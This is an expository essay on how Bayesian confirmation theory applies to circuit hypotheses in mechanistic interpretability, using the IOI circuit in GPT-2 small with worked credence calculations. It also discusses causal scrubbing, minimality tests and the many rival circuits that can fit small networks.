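Salmon admits that he knows of no real scientific case with results this strange. He suspects that scientists usually know more about their hypotheses than that some evidence confirms them, and he recommends using at least rough estimates of the probabilities.

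Circuit researchers should expect a more ordinary failure, in which evidence supports a hypothesis but counts against something the hypothesis entails. Yablo and Fitelson discuss the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a zoo visitor who sees a striped animal that looks like a zebra. If it is a zebra, then it is not a mule painted to look like one. But if a painted mule is just as likely to look this way as a zebra, seeing the animal makes both possibilities more probable, and so lowers the probability that it is not a painted mule.

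A rival explanation of a circuit's behaviour can have the same role as the mule. In an earlier illustration, a researcher gave the IOI hypothesis, H, a credence of 0.2 and expected a passing score with probability 0.9 if H was true and 0.3 if it was false. Let R be a rival hypothesis on which the same 26 heads form the circuit, but head 9.9 helps in some way other than copying names. She also gives R a credence of 0.2. A pass has probability 0.9 if R is true and 0.1 if neither H nor R is true, which keeps its probability given ¬H at 0.3. After a pass, her credences in H and R both rise to 0.43. Her credence that R is false falls from 0.80 to 0.57, even though H entails that R is false. She needs other evidence to tell H and R apart, such as the test of the head's weights.

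*How to Think About Indirect Confirmation* (2023) argues that it is unsound to reason from evidence to a theory and then from the theory to its other consequences, although people find this natural. So if a test raises belief in the whole-circuit hypothesis H, that alone doesn't tell us whether belief in any particular component claim should rise, or by how much.

### Strevens's formula for the gain of a part

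We can still work out how much a part would gain if the evidence affected it only through its effect on the whole circuit. Strevens (2001), in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, isolated this effect to divide the blame for failed predictions, but the same reasoning applies to successes. A claim's partial posterior is the credence it would end up with if this were the only effect.

Let k be the probability that Ci is true if H is false:

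$$k = P(C_i \mid \neg H)$$

If H is true, Ci is certain. If H is false, Ci has probability k. Before the test, then,

$$P(C_i) = P(H) + k\,[1 - P(H)]$$

Now suppose that E changes the credence in H but leaves k as it was. Writing P⁺ for the partial posterior,

$$P^+(C_i) = P(H \mid E) + k\,[1 - P(H \mid E)]$$

Subtracting one line from the other gives the formula:

$$P^+(C_i) - P(C_i) = (1 - k)\,[P(H \mid E) - P(H)]$$

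Credence in a part rises by (1 − k) times as much as credence in the whole. Any credence H gains must come from possibilities in which H is false. Ci is already true in a fraction k of those, so shifting their credence to H doesn't raise credence in Ci. Credence in Ci rises only by the amount shifted from the remaining possibilities, in which Ci is false.

As an illustration, take a hypothesis with three independent component claims, each with a credence of 0.6. The credence in H is 0.6³, or 0.216. Suppose that E has a probability of 0.95 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false. By Bayes' rule,

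$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.216}{0.95 \times 0.216 + 0.3 \times 0.784} \approx 0.466$$

so H gains 0.25. For each part,

$$k = \frac{0.6 - 0.216}{1 - 0.216} \approx 0.49$$

Credence in each part therefore rises by about 0.51 × 0.25, or 0.13, from 0.60 to 0.73. Credence in H has more than doubled but is still below one half.

Now suppose the researcher is almost sure of one claim, at 0.9, and undecided about the other two, at 0.5. H rises from 0.225 to 0.48, a gain about as large as before. The claim at 0.9 has a k of 0.87, so it receives only 13% of the gain and moves to 0.93. The claims at 0.5 have a k of 0.35, so each receives 65% of the gain and moves to 0.66.

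The two doubtful claims gain more because they are the most likely to be false if H is false. The researcher's low credence in H came mostly from her doubts about them, so a success that raises her credence in H must also reduce those doubts. The claim at 0.9 gains less because she would have expected it to be true even if H were false.

There is a simpler way to put this. Whenever Ci is false, H is false too, so 1 − k equals P(¬Ci)/P(¬H). Substituting this into the formula gives

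$$\frac{P^+(\neg C_i)}{P(\neg C_i)} = \frac{P(\neg H \mid E)}{P(\neg H)}$$

Doubt about each part shrinks by the same proportion as doubt about the whole. With three claims, each at probability 0.6, the probability that H is false falls by 32%, from 0.784 to 0.534. The probability that a given part is false also falls by 32%, from 0.40 to 0.27.

For a long hypothesis, this makes the gains very small. In the IOI illustration, the researcher's credence in H rose from 0.2 to 0.43. The 59 claims, if independent and equally credible, started at about 0.973 each. A pass removes 29% of the doubt about each one, so they rise to 0.981. If she had given one claim only 0.6, while still giving H 0.2, that claim would have risen to 0.71. According to the formula, a whole-circuit success is most useful to a researcher who doubts one or two claims and is confident in the rest.

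### When the formula gives the right answer

The partial posterior equals the true posterior, P(Ci | E), when E bears on Ci only through H. This means that once we suppose H false, E must be equally probable whether or not Ci is true:

$$P(E \mid C_i \wedge \neg H) = P(E \mid \neg C_i)$$

(Adding ¬H on the right would be redundant, because ¬Ci entails it.) Learning E then leaves k unchanged, as assumed in the derivation.

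A faulty three-digit combination lock might open 95% of the time for the right combination and 30% of the time for any wrong one, no matter how many digits are wrong. If someone tries a combination and the lock opens, the formula gives an exact answer for each digit. A circuit would satisfy the condition if its heads formed a single chain, with no duplicates and no path that bypassed any of them, so that any mistake in the hypothesis left the same chance of a good score.

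Circuits aren't usually like this, because a partly correct one can score well. The naive 13-head version of the IOI circuit even scored better than the full one. If a hypothesis with one mistake is much more likely to pass than one with ten, a pass is evidence about how many mistakes H has, even if H is false.

To allow for this, let kE be the probability that Ci is true given that H is false and the circuit passed anyway. The true gain is then

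$$P(C_i \mid E) - P(C_i) = (1 - k)\,[P(H \mid E) - P(H)] + (k_E - k)\,[1 - P(H \mid E)]$$

The added term is positive when the truth of Ci makes a pass more probable even if the hypothesis is false, and negative when it makes a pass less probable. For the copying and suppressing heads, the probability of C2 gained 0.044 through H but lost 0.175 directly, a net fall of 0.13.

The difference can be large even when the whole gains as much as before. The example below again uses three independent claims, each with a probability of 0.6. E has a probability of 0.95 if H is true and about 0.3 on average if H is false, so the probability of H always rises from 0.22 to 0.47. The cases differ only in how particular mistakes affect the probability of E.

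| Probability of a pass when H is false | C1 after | C2 after | C3 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, whatever the mistake | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 with one false claim, 0.06 with two, 0.03 with three | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 if only C3 is false, 0.15 otherwise | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The formula gives 0.73 in every case, but it is right only for the top row. When the chance of passing drops with each additional mistake, 0.73 is too low, because even if H is false, a pass suggests that only one claim is wrong, and any given claim is probably not the one. When C3 makes no difference to the score, the formula raises belief in C3 too much and belief in C1 and C2 too little.

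The component claims of a real circuit differ in the same way. A false claim that a head belongs to the circuit may not lower the faithfulness score. If head 9.0 does no useful work, for example, a circuit that includes it may score just as high as one that doesn't. A false exclusion claim is more serious, because the test ablates a head that the model needs. Role claims don't affect the score, so a pass shouldn't change belief in them if they are independent of the other claims. The formula is therefore at best a rough guide to circuits, and a researcher who applies it to a claim should first ask how the score would change if that claim were false.

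The same problem affects the auxiliary assumptions. Suppose that many different circuits pass faithfulness tests that use mean ablation. Salmon warns against counting these successes as evidence that mean ablation is suitable, even though each test assumed it was. Each success can raise the probability of the conjunction of H and A while lowering the probability of A.

This could easily happen if an unsuitable reference value makes tests too easy. Suppose A, the claim that mean ablation is suitable, has a credence of 0.8 and each circuit hypothesis has a credence of 0.5, all independently. If mean ablation is suitable, correct circuits pass with probability 0.9 and incorrect ones with probability 0.3. If it is too lenient, all circuits pass with probability 0.9. After one circuit passes, credence in the conjunction of its hypothesis H and A rises from 0.40 to 0.55, but credence in A falls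 from 0.80 to 0.73. After five different circuits pass, credence in A falls to 0.35. With so many successes and no failures, the researcher should begin to suspect the test. The IOI circuit's much lower score under resample ablation gives a practical reason for this worry, although it doesn't show which reference value is at fault.

One guarantee holds however mistakes affect the score. Yablo and Fitelson attribute it to the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, who called it "dragging". A consequence must gain if the hypothesis ends up more probable than the consequence was at the start:

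$$P(H \mid E) > P(C_i)$$

This is because H can never be more probable than a claim it entails, so if H rises above a claim's starting probability, the claim's probability must rise too. None of the three claims at 0.6 has this guarantee, because H reaches only 0.47, but a claim that started at 0.4 would. The 59 claims of the IOI hypothesis start at about 0.97 each, so H would have to rise above 0.97 to guarantee an increase. A single faithfulness score won't raise H that far, so researchers can rely on this guarantee only for claims they seriously doubted.

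### What changes when the claims are correlated

The worked examples treated the component claims as independent, so that learning whether one was true would not change the credence in another. Real component claims often depend on each other. Claims about several heads are positively correlated if they came from the same patching experiments, because experiments that were misleading about one head were probably misleading about the others. If two heads are candidates for the same function, the claims about them can be negatively correlated, because evidence that one head performs it is a reason to doubt that the other does.

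Strevens's formula still holds when the claims are correlated, because its derivation doesn't assume independence. But correlation changes P(H) and k. The next illustration again uses three claims, each with a credence of 0.6. E has a probability of 0.95 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false, whichever claims are wrong. Only the correlation among the claims varies.

| Relation among the claims | H before | k | H after | Each part after |
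|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negatively correlated | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Independent | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Positively correlated | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| All true or all false | 0.60 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The more positively correlated the claims are, the more the same result raises belief in each one. If they are either all true or all false, k is 0 and belief in each part rises as much as belief in the whole, so testing the circuit is no different from testing one of its parts. If the claims are negatively correlated, H was improbable from the start. The researcher expects most of the claims to be true even if H is false, so a pass raises her confidence in them less.

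Two claims can belong to the same hypothesis without being strongly correlated, though. Whether head 9.9 copies names and whether head 2.2 attends to the previous token are separate facts about the network's weights. Wang and colleagues put both claims in H, but a researcher needs some further reason to expect them to be true or false together.

Claims that start out independent don't stay independent after a test. Salmon traces the odd behaviour of conjunctions to the way evidence can change how much one claim bears on another. In the example with three independent claims at 0.6, each ends up at 0.73. If they were still independent, the credence in H would be 0.73³, or about 0.39, but it is 0.47. The success has made them positively correlated, so a researcher can't calculate her credence in the whole by multiplying her new credences in the parts.

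This also affects how she should respond to later evidence. Before the test, learning that C1 is true would not have changed her confidence in C2, but now it raises that confidence from 0.73 to 0.78. If she instead learns that C1 is false, then H is false too, and her confidence in C2 returns to 0.60, its value before the test.

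## Which parts earn a share of the success?

Strevens's formula gives every doubtful part of a hypothesis a share of a success, even a part that had nothing to do with that success. Philosophers call the extreme case tacking by conjunction. If evidence supports a hypothesis, it usually also supports that hypothesis with an irrelevant claim added. For example, Kepler's laws support Newton's theory of gravitation because they follow from it. They also follow from Newton's theory combined with creationism, so they support that combination too.

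The same thing can happen with a circuit. Suppose C1 and C2 are each the claim that a certain head belongs to the circuit, and C3 is a claim about what a third head does. The claims are independent, and each starts with a credence of 0.6. The circuit passes a faithfulness test with probability 0.95 if C1 and C2 are both true and 0.3 otherwise, whatever the third head does. After a pass, credence in H rises from 0.22 to 0.38. C1 and C2 each rise from 0.60 to 0.78, but C3 stays at 0.60. Strevens's formula would give all three 0.69.

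### The standard Bayesian reply

Most Bayesians accept that the enlarged hypothesis gains support but add that it gains less than the original did. Fitelson (2002), in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, proved this for claims that are probabilistically independent of the hypothesis, of the evidence and of the two together. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, needed a weaker assumption. Let B be the original hypothesis and X the added claim. X is irrelevant if, given B, it makes no difference to the probability of E. Then

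$$P(B \wedge X \mid E) - P(B \wedge X) = P(X \mid B)\,[P(B \mid E) - P(B)]$$

The evidence multiplies the probabilities of B and B ∧ X by the same factor, but the probability of B ∧ X rises by less because it started lower. In the illustration, B is C1 ∧ C2, whose probability rises by 0.28. Adding C3 reduces the gain to 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.17.

This reply depends on how we measure support. By the ratio measure, P(H | E)/P(H), adding the irrelevant claim doesn't reduce support, because the ratio is the same with or without it. Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, found a further problem when the evidence is unfavourable. They imagine a Dr. Cheap, who responds to evidence against his hypothesis by adding an irrelevant claim to it and pointing out that the evidence counts less heavily against the combination. By the difference measure he is right, and he can keep adding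 such claims until the evidence hardly counts against the combination at all.

Crupi and Tentori prefer a measure they call Z. When a probability rises, Z is the rise divided by the distance from the initial probability to 1. When it falls, Z is the fall divided by the initial probability, with a minus sign. The table applies four measures to the illustration.

| Measure | Pass: C1 ∧ C2 | Pass: with C3 added | Fail: C1 ∧ C2 | Fail: with C3 added |
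|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| Ratio | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.17 | 2.27 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Z | 0.44 | 0.21 | −0.89 | −0.89 |

For the two ratios, 1 means no effect. Z is the only measure on which the added claim reduces the confirmation from a success but not the disconfirmation from a failure. A Bayesian could instead accept that irrelevant claims reduce both. Crupi and Tentori object that a result that refutes a hypothesis also refutes every conjunction containing it, and that refutation shouldn't come in degrees.

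The philosopher Gerhard Schurz makes three objections to the idea that the evidence still supports the enlarged hypothesis, only less. One is that this holds only for some measures of support. Another concerns hypotheses formed by adding a claim directly to the evidence. "I feel good" raises the probability of "I feel good and you feel bad", but only because the evidence is half of that hypothesis. Most people would say the evidence gives the hypothesis no support at all, rather than a little.

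His remaining objection is that we can't tell from a low degree of support why it is low. Suppose we learn that a die showed an even number. The probability of "the die showed 6" rises from 1/6 to 1/3. If the chance of rain tomorrow is one half, the probability of "the die showed 4 or 6, and it will rain tomorrow" also rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Every measure in the table gives these two hypotheses the same score, although the second includes a claim about the weather, which the die has no bearing on.

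Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, argues instead that the intuition against tacking is mistaken. He has a point about H as a whole, which did become more probable in the illustration, and people who leave the probability of C3 at 0.60 have not been misled. But they would be misled if they took a good score for H as support for every part of H. This is an easy mistake to make with a circuit paper, because the faithfulness score and the role labels describe the same heads.

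### Genuine confirmation

Schippers and Schurz (2017), in *Genuine Coherence as Mutual Confirmation Between Content Elements*, use a stricter notion, genuine confirmation, which looks at what the evidence does to the parts of a hypothesis. It therefore needs a definition of a part. A content element of H is a claim C that meets three requirements:

1. H entails C.
2. C is not equivalent to a conjunction of shorter claims.
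3. No predicate or subformula in C can be swapped for an arbitrary one with H still entailing the result.

A content part is a non-redundant conjunction of content elements. The third requirement rules out artificial consequences such as "either the IOI hypothesis is true or its circuit scores below 85%". H would still entail this disjunction if we replaced "its circuit scores below 85%" with "the moon is made of cheese", so the disjunction is not a content element.

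E fully genuinely confirms H if it raises the probability of every content part of H that goes beyond E. It partially genuinely confirms H if it raises the probability of at least one such part, along with everything that part contains, and doesn't lower the probability of any other. In the illustration, a pass fully genuinely confirms C1 ∧ C2 but only partially genuinely confirms H, because the probability of C3 doesn't change. In the earlier example, the hypothesis was that one head copies the name and another suppresses it. The high logit lowered credence in the suppressing head, so it didn't genuinely confirm that hypothesis even partially.

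Full confirmation requires every conjunction of elements to gain support, as well as every element, because evidence can support each of two claims and still count against their conjunction, as in the chess tournament. The 59 claims of the IOI hypothesis have more than 10¹⁷ conjunctions, too many to check. A researcher can still show that confirmation is not full by finding one part that didn't gain support.

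A quantitative version averages the support over all content parts. On the difference measure, the three parts of C1 ∧ C2 gain an average of 0.21. Adding C3 makes seven parts and lowers the average to 0.14. Schippers and Schurz later showed that adding an irrelevant claim lowers this average on all the main measures, including the ratio measure. Their result answers the objection about choosing between measures.

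### One unconfirmed part limits the whole

Local holism already raised the point that H can't become more probable than a part whose probability doesn't change. Enough evidence might seem to overcome this limit. By a well-known theorem, the probability of H approaches 1 as evidence accumulates, if each piece favours H by at least some fixed margin and the pieces are independent of one another both when H is true and when H is false.

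In the next table, the circuit from the illustration passes one test after another, with the same probabilities each time. The tests are independent once we know which claims are true.

| Passes in a row | C1 ∧ C2 | C3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.60 | just under 0.60 |

H's probability levels off below 0.60 because the tests are not independent when H is false. At first, H can be false in many ways, and the probability of a pass if H is false is only 0.42. Each pass makes it more likely that if H is false, only C3 is wrong, and a circuit with only C3 wrong passes as often as a correct one. After five passes, the probability of a sixth is 0.94 if H is false and 0.95 if it is true, so a sixth pass barely raises H's probability. Schurz proves more generally that if H has a content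 part that no accumulation of the evidence confirms, H's probability can't rise above that part's starting probability.

For the IOI hypothesis, this limit could be quite low. In the earlier illustration, the researcher gave each of the 59 claims a credence of about 0.973. The 26 role claims among them don't affect the faithfulness score. If they are independent of the other claims, the probability that all 26 are true is 0.973²⁶, or about 0.49, and no number of faithfulness tests will change it. After one pass, her credence in H was 0.43. A second pass with the same likelihoods would raise it to 0.69, but H includes the role claims, so it can't be more probable than they are. She has to raise the probability of a pass given that H is false, because the most likely mistake is now a wrong role, which the test can't detect.

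More prompts or a better reference value won't raise this limit. Only evidence about the roles can.

### Was the part needed?

Schurz proposes two conditions that a part of a hypothesis must meet to share in the confirmation of the whole. The part must be needed to make the evidence probable, and it must not be something the researcher could have fitted to any result. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a part can meet both and still gain no confirmation. Boge adds a third condition, about rival hypotheses.

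More exactly, the first condition says that a part C of H gains support only if no other selection of H's content elements makes E at least as probable without entailing C. In the illustration, C1 ∧ C2 gives a pass a probability of 0.95 without C3, so C3 is not needed. C1 is needed, because C2 ∧ C3 gives a pass a probability of only 0.69. An appendix to *Inferential Rules for Confirmatory Robustness* (Lehtinen 2026) uses the condition in the same way for scientific models. If a modeller adds "the moon is made of green cheese" to a model's assumptions, the result still follows, but it also followed from the original assumptions, so confirming the result does not support the added claim.

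The condition is too strict when claims are correlated. Suppose C1 and C3 came from the same patching experiments, so that C3 has a probability of 0.7 if C1 is true and 0.45 if it is false. C3 still starts at 0.60 and makes no difference to the score, but after a pass it rises to 0.64, because the pass supports C1 and C1 supports C3. Lehtinen replies that anyone who proposes probabilities that break the condition must show that those probabilities are rational. That seems easy here, since both claims rest on the same experiments. The condition is more plausible as a rule about which parts the evidence supports directly.

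For claims about membership in a circuit, the condition is close to minimality. If a circuit scores as well without a component, its good score didn't depend on the claim that the component belongs to it. For example, the naive IOI circuit, with 13 heads, scored better than the full circuit, with 26, so the faithfulness score gives little or no direct support to including the other 13. The evidence for those heads comes from the knockout experiments.

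Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this kind of question into statistical tests. They worked with connections between components, not whole heads, and set three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other. Shi and colleagues allowed the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
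- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- Minimality: no connection in the circuit should be unnecessary.

In the minimality test, Shi and colleagues deliberately tacked a random path onto the circuit, assumed it was irrelevant, removed one of its connections and recorded the change in the score. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit, to estimate how much removing an irrelevant connection changes the score. They then removed each real connection in turn. A connection counted as necessary if removing it changed the score more than at least 90% of the irrelevant removals did. The circuit failed if any connection fell significantly below this standard, after a correction for testing many connections.

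They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two were in transformers whose weights came from a compiler, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models.

| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, first | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled, second | Compute the proportion of x's in a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
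| Induction | Continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Give the next variable name in a description of a Python function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Name the indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Complete a date range with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed everything were the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits came from much smaller models.

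A circuit that fails minimality may still need most of its connections. When Shi and colleagues pruned the IOI circuit's connections, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% before faithfulness changed much. For the greater-than circuit, the figure was about 50%. These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in the IOI circuit had some effect, because a head can be necessary even if several of its connections are not.

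Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't show a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would miss a real one. The docstring circuit passed the minimality test even though they could still remove a few of its connections without harm. Removing an irrelevant connection from that small model changed almost nothing, so a connection with even a tiny effect counted as necessary. A connection that seems to do nothing might also matter when something else is missing, since self-repair can distort the scores of single components.

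Shi and colleagues also compared the four circuits found by hand with random ones, which is a much easier test to pass. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model. These two circuits therefore capture something real, even if some of their parts didn't contribute to the result.

### Was the part fitted to the result?

Schurz's second condition is about explanations that someone adjusts after seeing the evidence. Suppose someone explains a recession by saying that God wanted it and that whatever God wants happens. This explanation entails the recession, so the recession raises the explanation's probability. But the general idea behind it, that God wants something and that whatever God wants happens, would have fitted a boom equally well, so the recession is no evidence for that idea. Curve fitting has the same problem. A polynomial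 with enough free coefficients can pass through any set of points, so a perfect fit to those points is no reason to trust the curve anywhere else.

Role labels are open to this problem. A researcher typically finds that a head matters, looks at where it attends on some prompts, and gives it a name that suits what she sees. The label rests on the general claim that the head has some role in the task that a person can describe. If she would have found a suitable name for any pattern of attention, the pattern she saw doesn't support that claim.

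*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence that interpretability methods can be this flexible. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper cites work in which several interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends running the same method on a randomized copy of the network and comparing the results. If the method finds equally convincing roles in the randomized copy, finding them in the trained network shows very little. The paper describes the tests of Shi and colleagues as the closest existing version of this comparison.

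The labels in the IOI circuit are less empty than the recession example. "Name mover" wouldn't suit a head that attends to punctuation, and Wang and colleagues left 118 heads without a role. Schurz's condition excludes only claims that could have fitted every possible result. But flexibility is a matter of degree, and a label from a short list fixed beforehand fits fewer possible results than one that a researcher invents for a particular head.

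A description can pass a strict-looking test because it was fitted to the model, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows. McCann, an independent researcher, trained a small two-layer transformer to track nested brackets and set numerical thresholds before the analysis, including a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of ablating single components. The first description of the model, written by hand, named the wrong head as the one that counts bracket depth. McCann replaced it with a description built from the trained weights, which guaranteed that the head numbers were right. The new description passed the ablation test easily, but McCann points out that it could hardly have failed, because it was the model itself, annotated. When McCann used it to predict the effects in copies of the model trained from other random starting points, the correlations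 were only 0.52 to 0.69. These lower correlations don't refute the roles assigned in the original model, since the copies may arrange the same computation differently, but they do mean that the first success was no evidence for those roles.

A label chosen to fit some evidence can still gain support from evidence that wasn't used to choose it. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.6 in a label. Its fit with the prompts she inspected doesn't raise her credence, because she chose it to fit them and would have found one that fit anyway. She then derives a prediction about new prompts from the label, and she expects the prediction to hold with probability 0.9 if the label is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. If the prediction holds, her credence rises to 0.87.

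Duplicate token head 0.10 in the IOI circuit would be a good candidate for such a test. The idea that it detects only repeated names would explain its weak response to repeated random tokens, but that idea is fitted to the response and gains no support from it. To test the idea on held-out prompts, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Write new sentences, not based on the original fifteen templates, in which either a name or an ordinary noun occurs twice.
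2. Predict that the head will attend from the second occurrence to the first much more strongly for names than for nouns, and say how large the difference must be.
3. Write down what other labels predict. If the head detects repeats of any kind, the difference should be small. If it attends to earlier names in general, it should attend just as strongly to a name that occurs only once.
4. Measure the same difference in the other 143 heads, in case most of them show it.
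5. Run the sentences, and drop the label if the difference falls short.

Holding back some of the original prompts would be a weaker test, because sentences from the same templates share most of their structure. Success on the new sentences would not be conclusive either, since false theories sometimes make good predictions. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release, correctly predicted how metals would behave when roasted or dissolved in acid. A test of attention also checks only part of the label. If head 0.10 attends to repeated names, another test would have to show that it passes this information to the S-inhibition heads.

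## Can a circuit pass its tests although one of its parts is wrong?

The illustrations so far have given a false hypothesis some chance of passing its test, often 0.3. That number is made up, but false hypotheses do sometimes pass. Errors in a hypothesis can cancel out and leave the score looking right. A rival circuit (a different circuit hypothesis for the same behaviour) can also pass the same tests, even though the two can't both be entirely true.

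### Causal scrubbing

In *Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) proposed a whole-circuit test that, unlike a faithfulness test, depends on the role labels. It works because a claim about what a component computes implies that some of its activations are interchangeable. For example, if a head records only whether a name is repeated, its activation on one prompt with a repeated name should work just as well on another such prompt.

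The researcher draws the hypothesis as a diagram of simple operations and matches each operation to a part of the network. In an example from Chan and colleagues, the input is three numbers. Part A supposedly checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D checks whether either condition holds. Part C and the third number supposedly don't matter. The test then goes roughly as follows:

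1. Pick a random input, such as (5, 6, 7). D should be "true" on this input.
2. Pick another random input on which D should also be "true", such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, pick a further input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about A, so its first number must be above 3. For B, pick one whose second number is 3 or less. For C, pick any input at all.
4. Inside A, randomize the second and third numbers too, because only the first should matter. Do the corresponding thing inside B.
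5. Compute D and the network's output from this mixture, and measure the error against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).
6. Repeat many times and compare the average error with that of the untouched network.

If the hypothesis is true, making all these swaps together should leave the average error unchanged. Researchers report the result as the share of the network's performance that remains.

Chan and colleagues applied this test to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. When they tested the claim that three particular heads pass the important information to the output, the model kept 93% of its performance. Adding a claim about what two of the heads depend on reduced this to 88%, and adding a claim about the other head instead reduced it to 84%. With both claims added, it was 72%. The separate reductions of 5 and 9 points add up to 14, but the combined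 reduction was 21, so how much one inaccurate claim lowered performance depended on which other claims the researchers tested with it. When they tested a simple account of how induction heads work in a two-layer language model, the model kept only 35% of its performance. They raised this to 86% by allowing information to flow through more pathways.

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. One of the method's developers later wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what such percentages meant. Even false hypotheses can score near 100%.

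### Errors that cancel out

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings were known, so it was clear which hypotheses were false. The method did well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. Of the 24 hypotheses about the order, the more wrong ones scored worse.

It failed on a program that adds up a list of numbers and then mistakenly adds 2 to the total. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores this last number. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces it with a random one, with these results:

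| True last number | Number after the swap | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 2 | 2 |

The swap changes the result half of the time, but it corrects the program's mistake as often as it doubles it. The average error therefore stays at 2, and the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. This happens even though the program does better than random answers, which would have an average error of 6.

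Only one part of this hypothesis is wrong, and it is an exclusion claim. Everything the hypothesis includes in the calculation really belongs there.

A hypothesis can also pass when it is wrong about everything. In another case from the same post, the task is to tell whether exactly one of two bits is 1. The program outputs the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it outputs the second. The program is right on half of the inputs. After the swaps, it is right half of the time on every input, so its average accuracy is the same.

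According to the post, cancellation is more likely when the network is bad at the task, because the swaps then have more room to improve its answers. Cancellation is still possible on the IOI task, even though GPT-2 small is very good at it. The IOI circuit is usually scored by logit difference, which has no upper limit, so a circuit can score higher than the model on some prompts even if the model always gives the right answer.

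For example, suppose the model's logit difference is 3.56 on every prompt. A circuit that gets 5.56 on half the prompts and 1.56 on the other half also averages 3.56, so its faithfulness gap is zero even though it is off by 2 on every prompt.

Researchers can catch this kind of error by comparing the circuit and the model on each prompt before averaging. In the table above, the average size of the change is 1, not 0. In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, readers also discussed scoring a hypothesis by the most damaging swaps it permits. But a prompt-by-prompt comparison penalizes a hypothesis for not reproducing random interference in the network's activations, even if that interference has no effect on average performance. A worst-case score gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

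Neither comparison detects the errors if they cancel on each prompt. The naive IOI circuit left out the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit, and the backup name movers, which can raise it. If these omissions roughly offset each other, the circuit could match the model on each prompt and still be wrong about both classes. This might partly explain why the naive circuit scored better than the full circuit. Knockouts can expose such errors by changing their effects so that they no longer cancel.

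Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two ways of computing the same thing inside one component. The post describes a program that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y, and a hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y. The two checks always agree for positive numbers, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. The pass is correct if the role claim covers only the component's inputs and outputs. To test whether the program computes reciprocals, a researcher has to represent each step separately in the diagram.

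### How many circuits can pass?

Cancellation lets a false hypothesis pass because the score leaves out information. Rival hypotheses can be a problem even when a circuit gives the right answer on every input. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every circuit. The networks received two bits and learned a logic gate, such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1.

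In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they tried removing every possible combination of neurons and connections. They called what remained a perfect circuit if it still computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate by looking for a threshold that divided its activations into 0s and 1s consistent with the neurons feeding into it.

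They found 85 perfect circuits with 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 536 per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. Testing only two algorithms, they found 159 ways to place them in the network. Each placement passed a strict causal test, in which replacing an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network always had the same effect on the output.

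As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These figures are underestimates, because Méloux and colleagues had to skip the larger circuits. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Some of the rival interpretations differ less than they seem to. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Both of the circuit's first-layer neurons are most active when neither input bit is 1, less active when one bit is 1, and least active when both are. With a threshold between the top two levels, a neuron computes NOR ("neither is 1"). With a threshold between the bottom two, it computes NAND ("not both are 1"). Half of the interpretations make the first neuron NAND and the second NOR, and the other half do the reverse. Someone who described each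 neuron as counting the 1s wouldn't have to choose between NAND and NOR.

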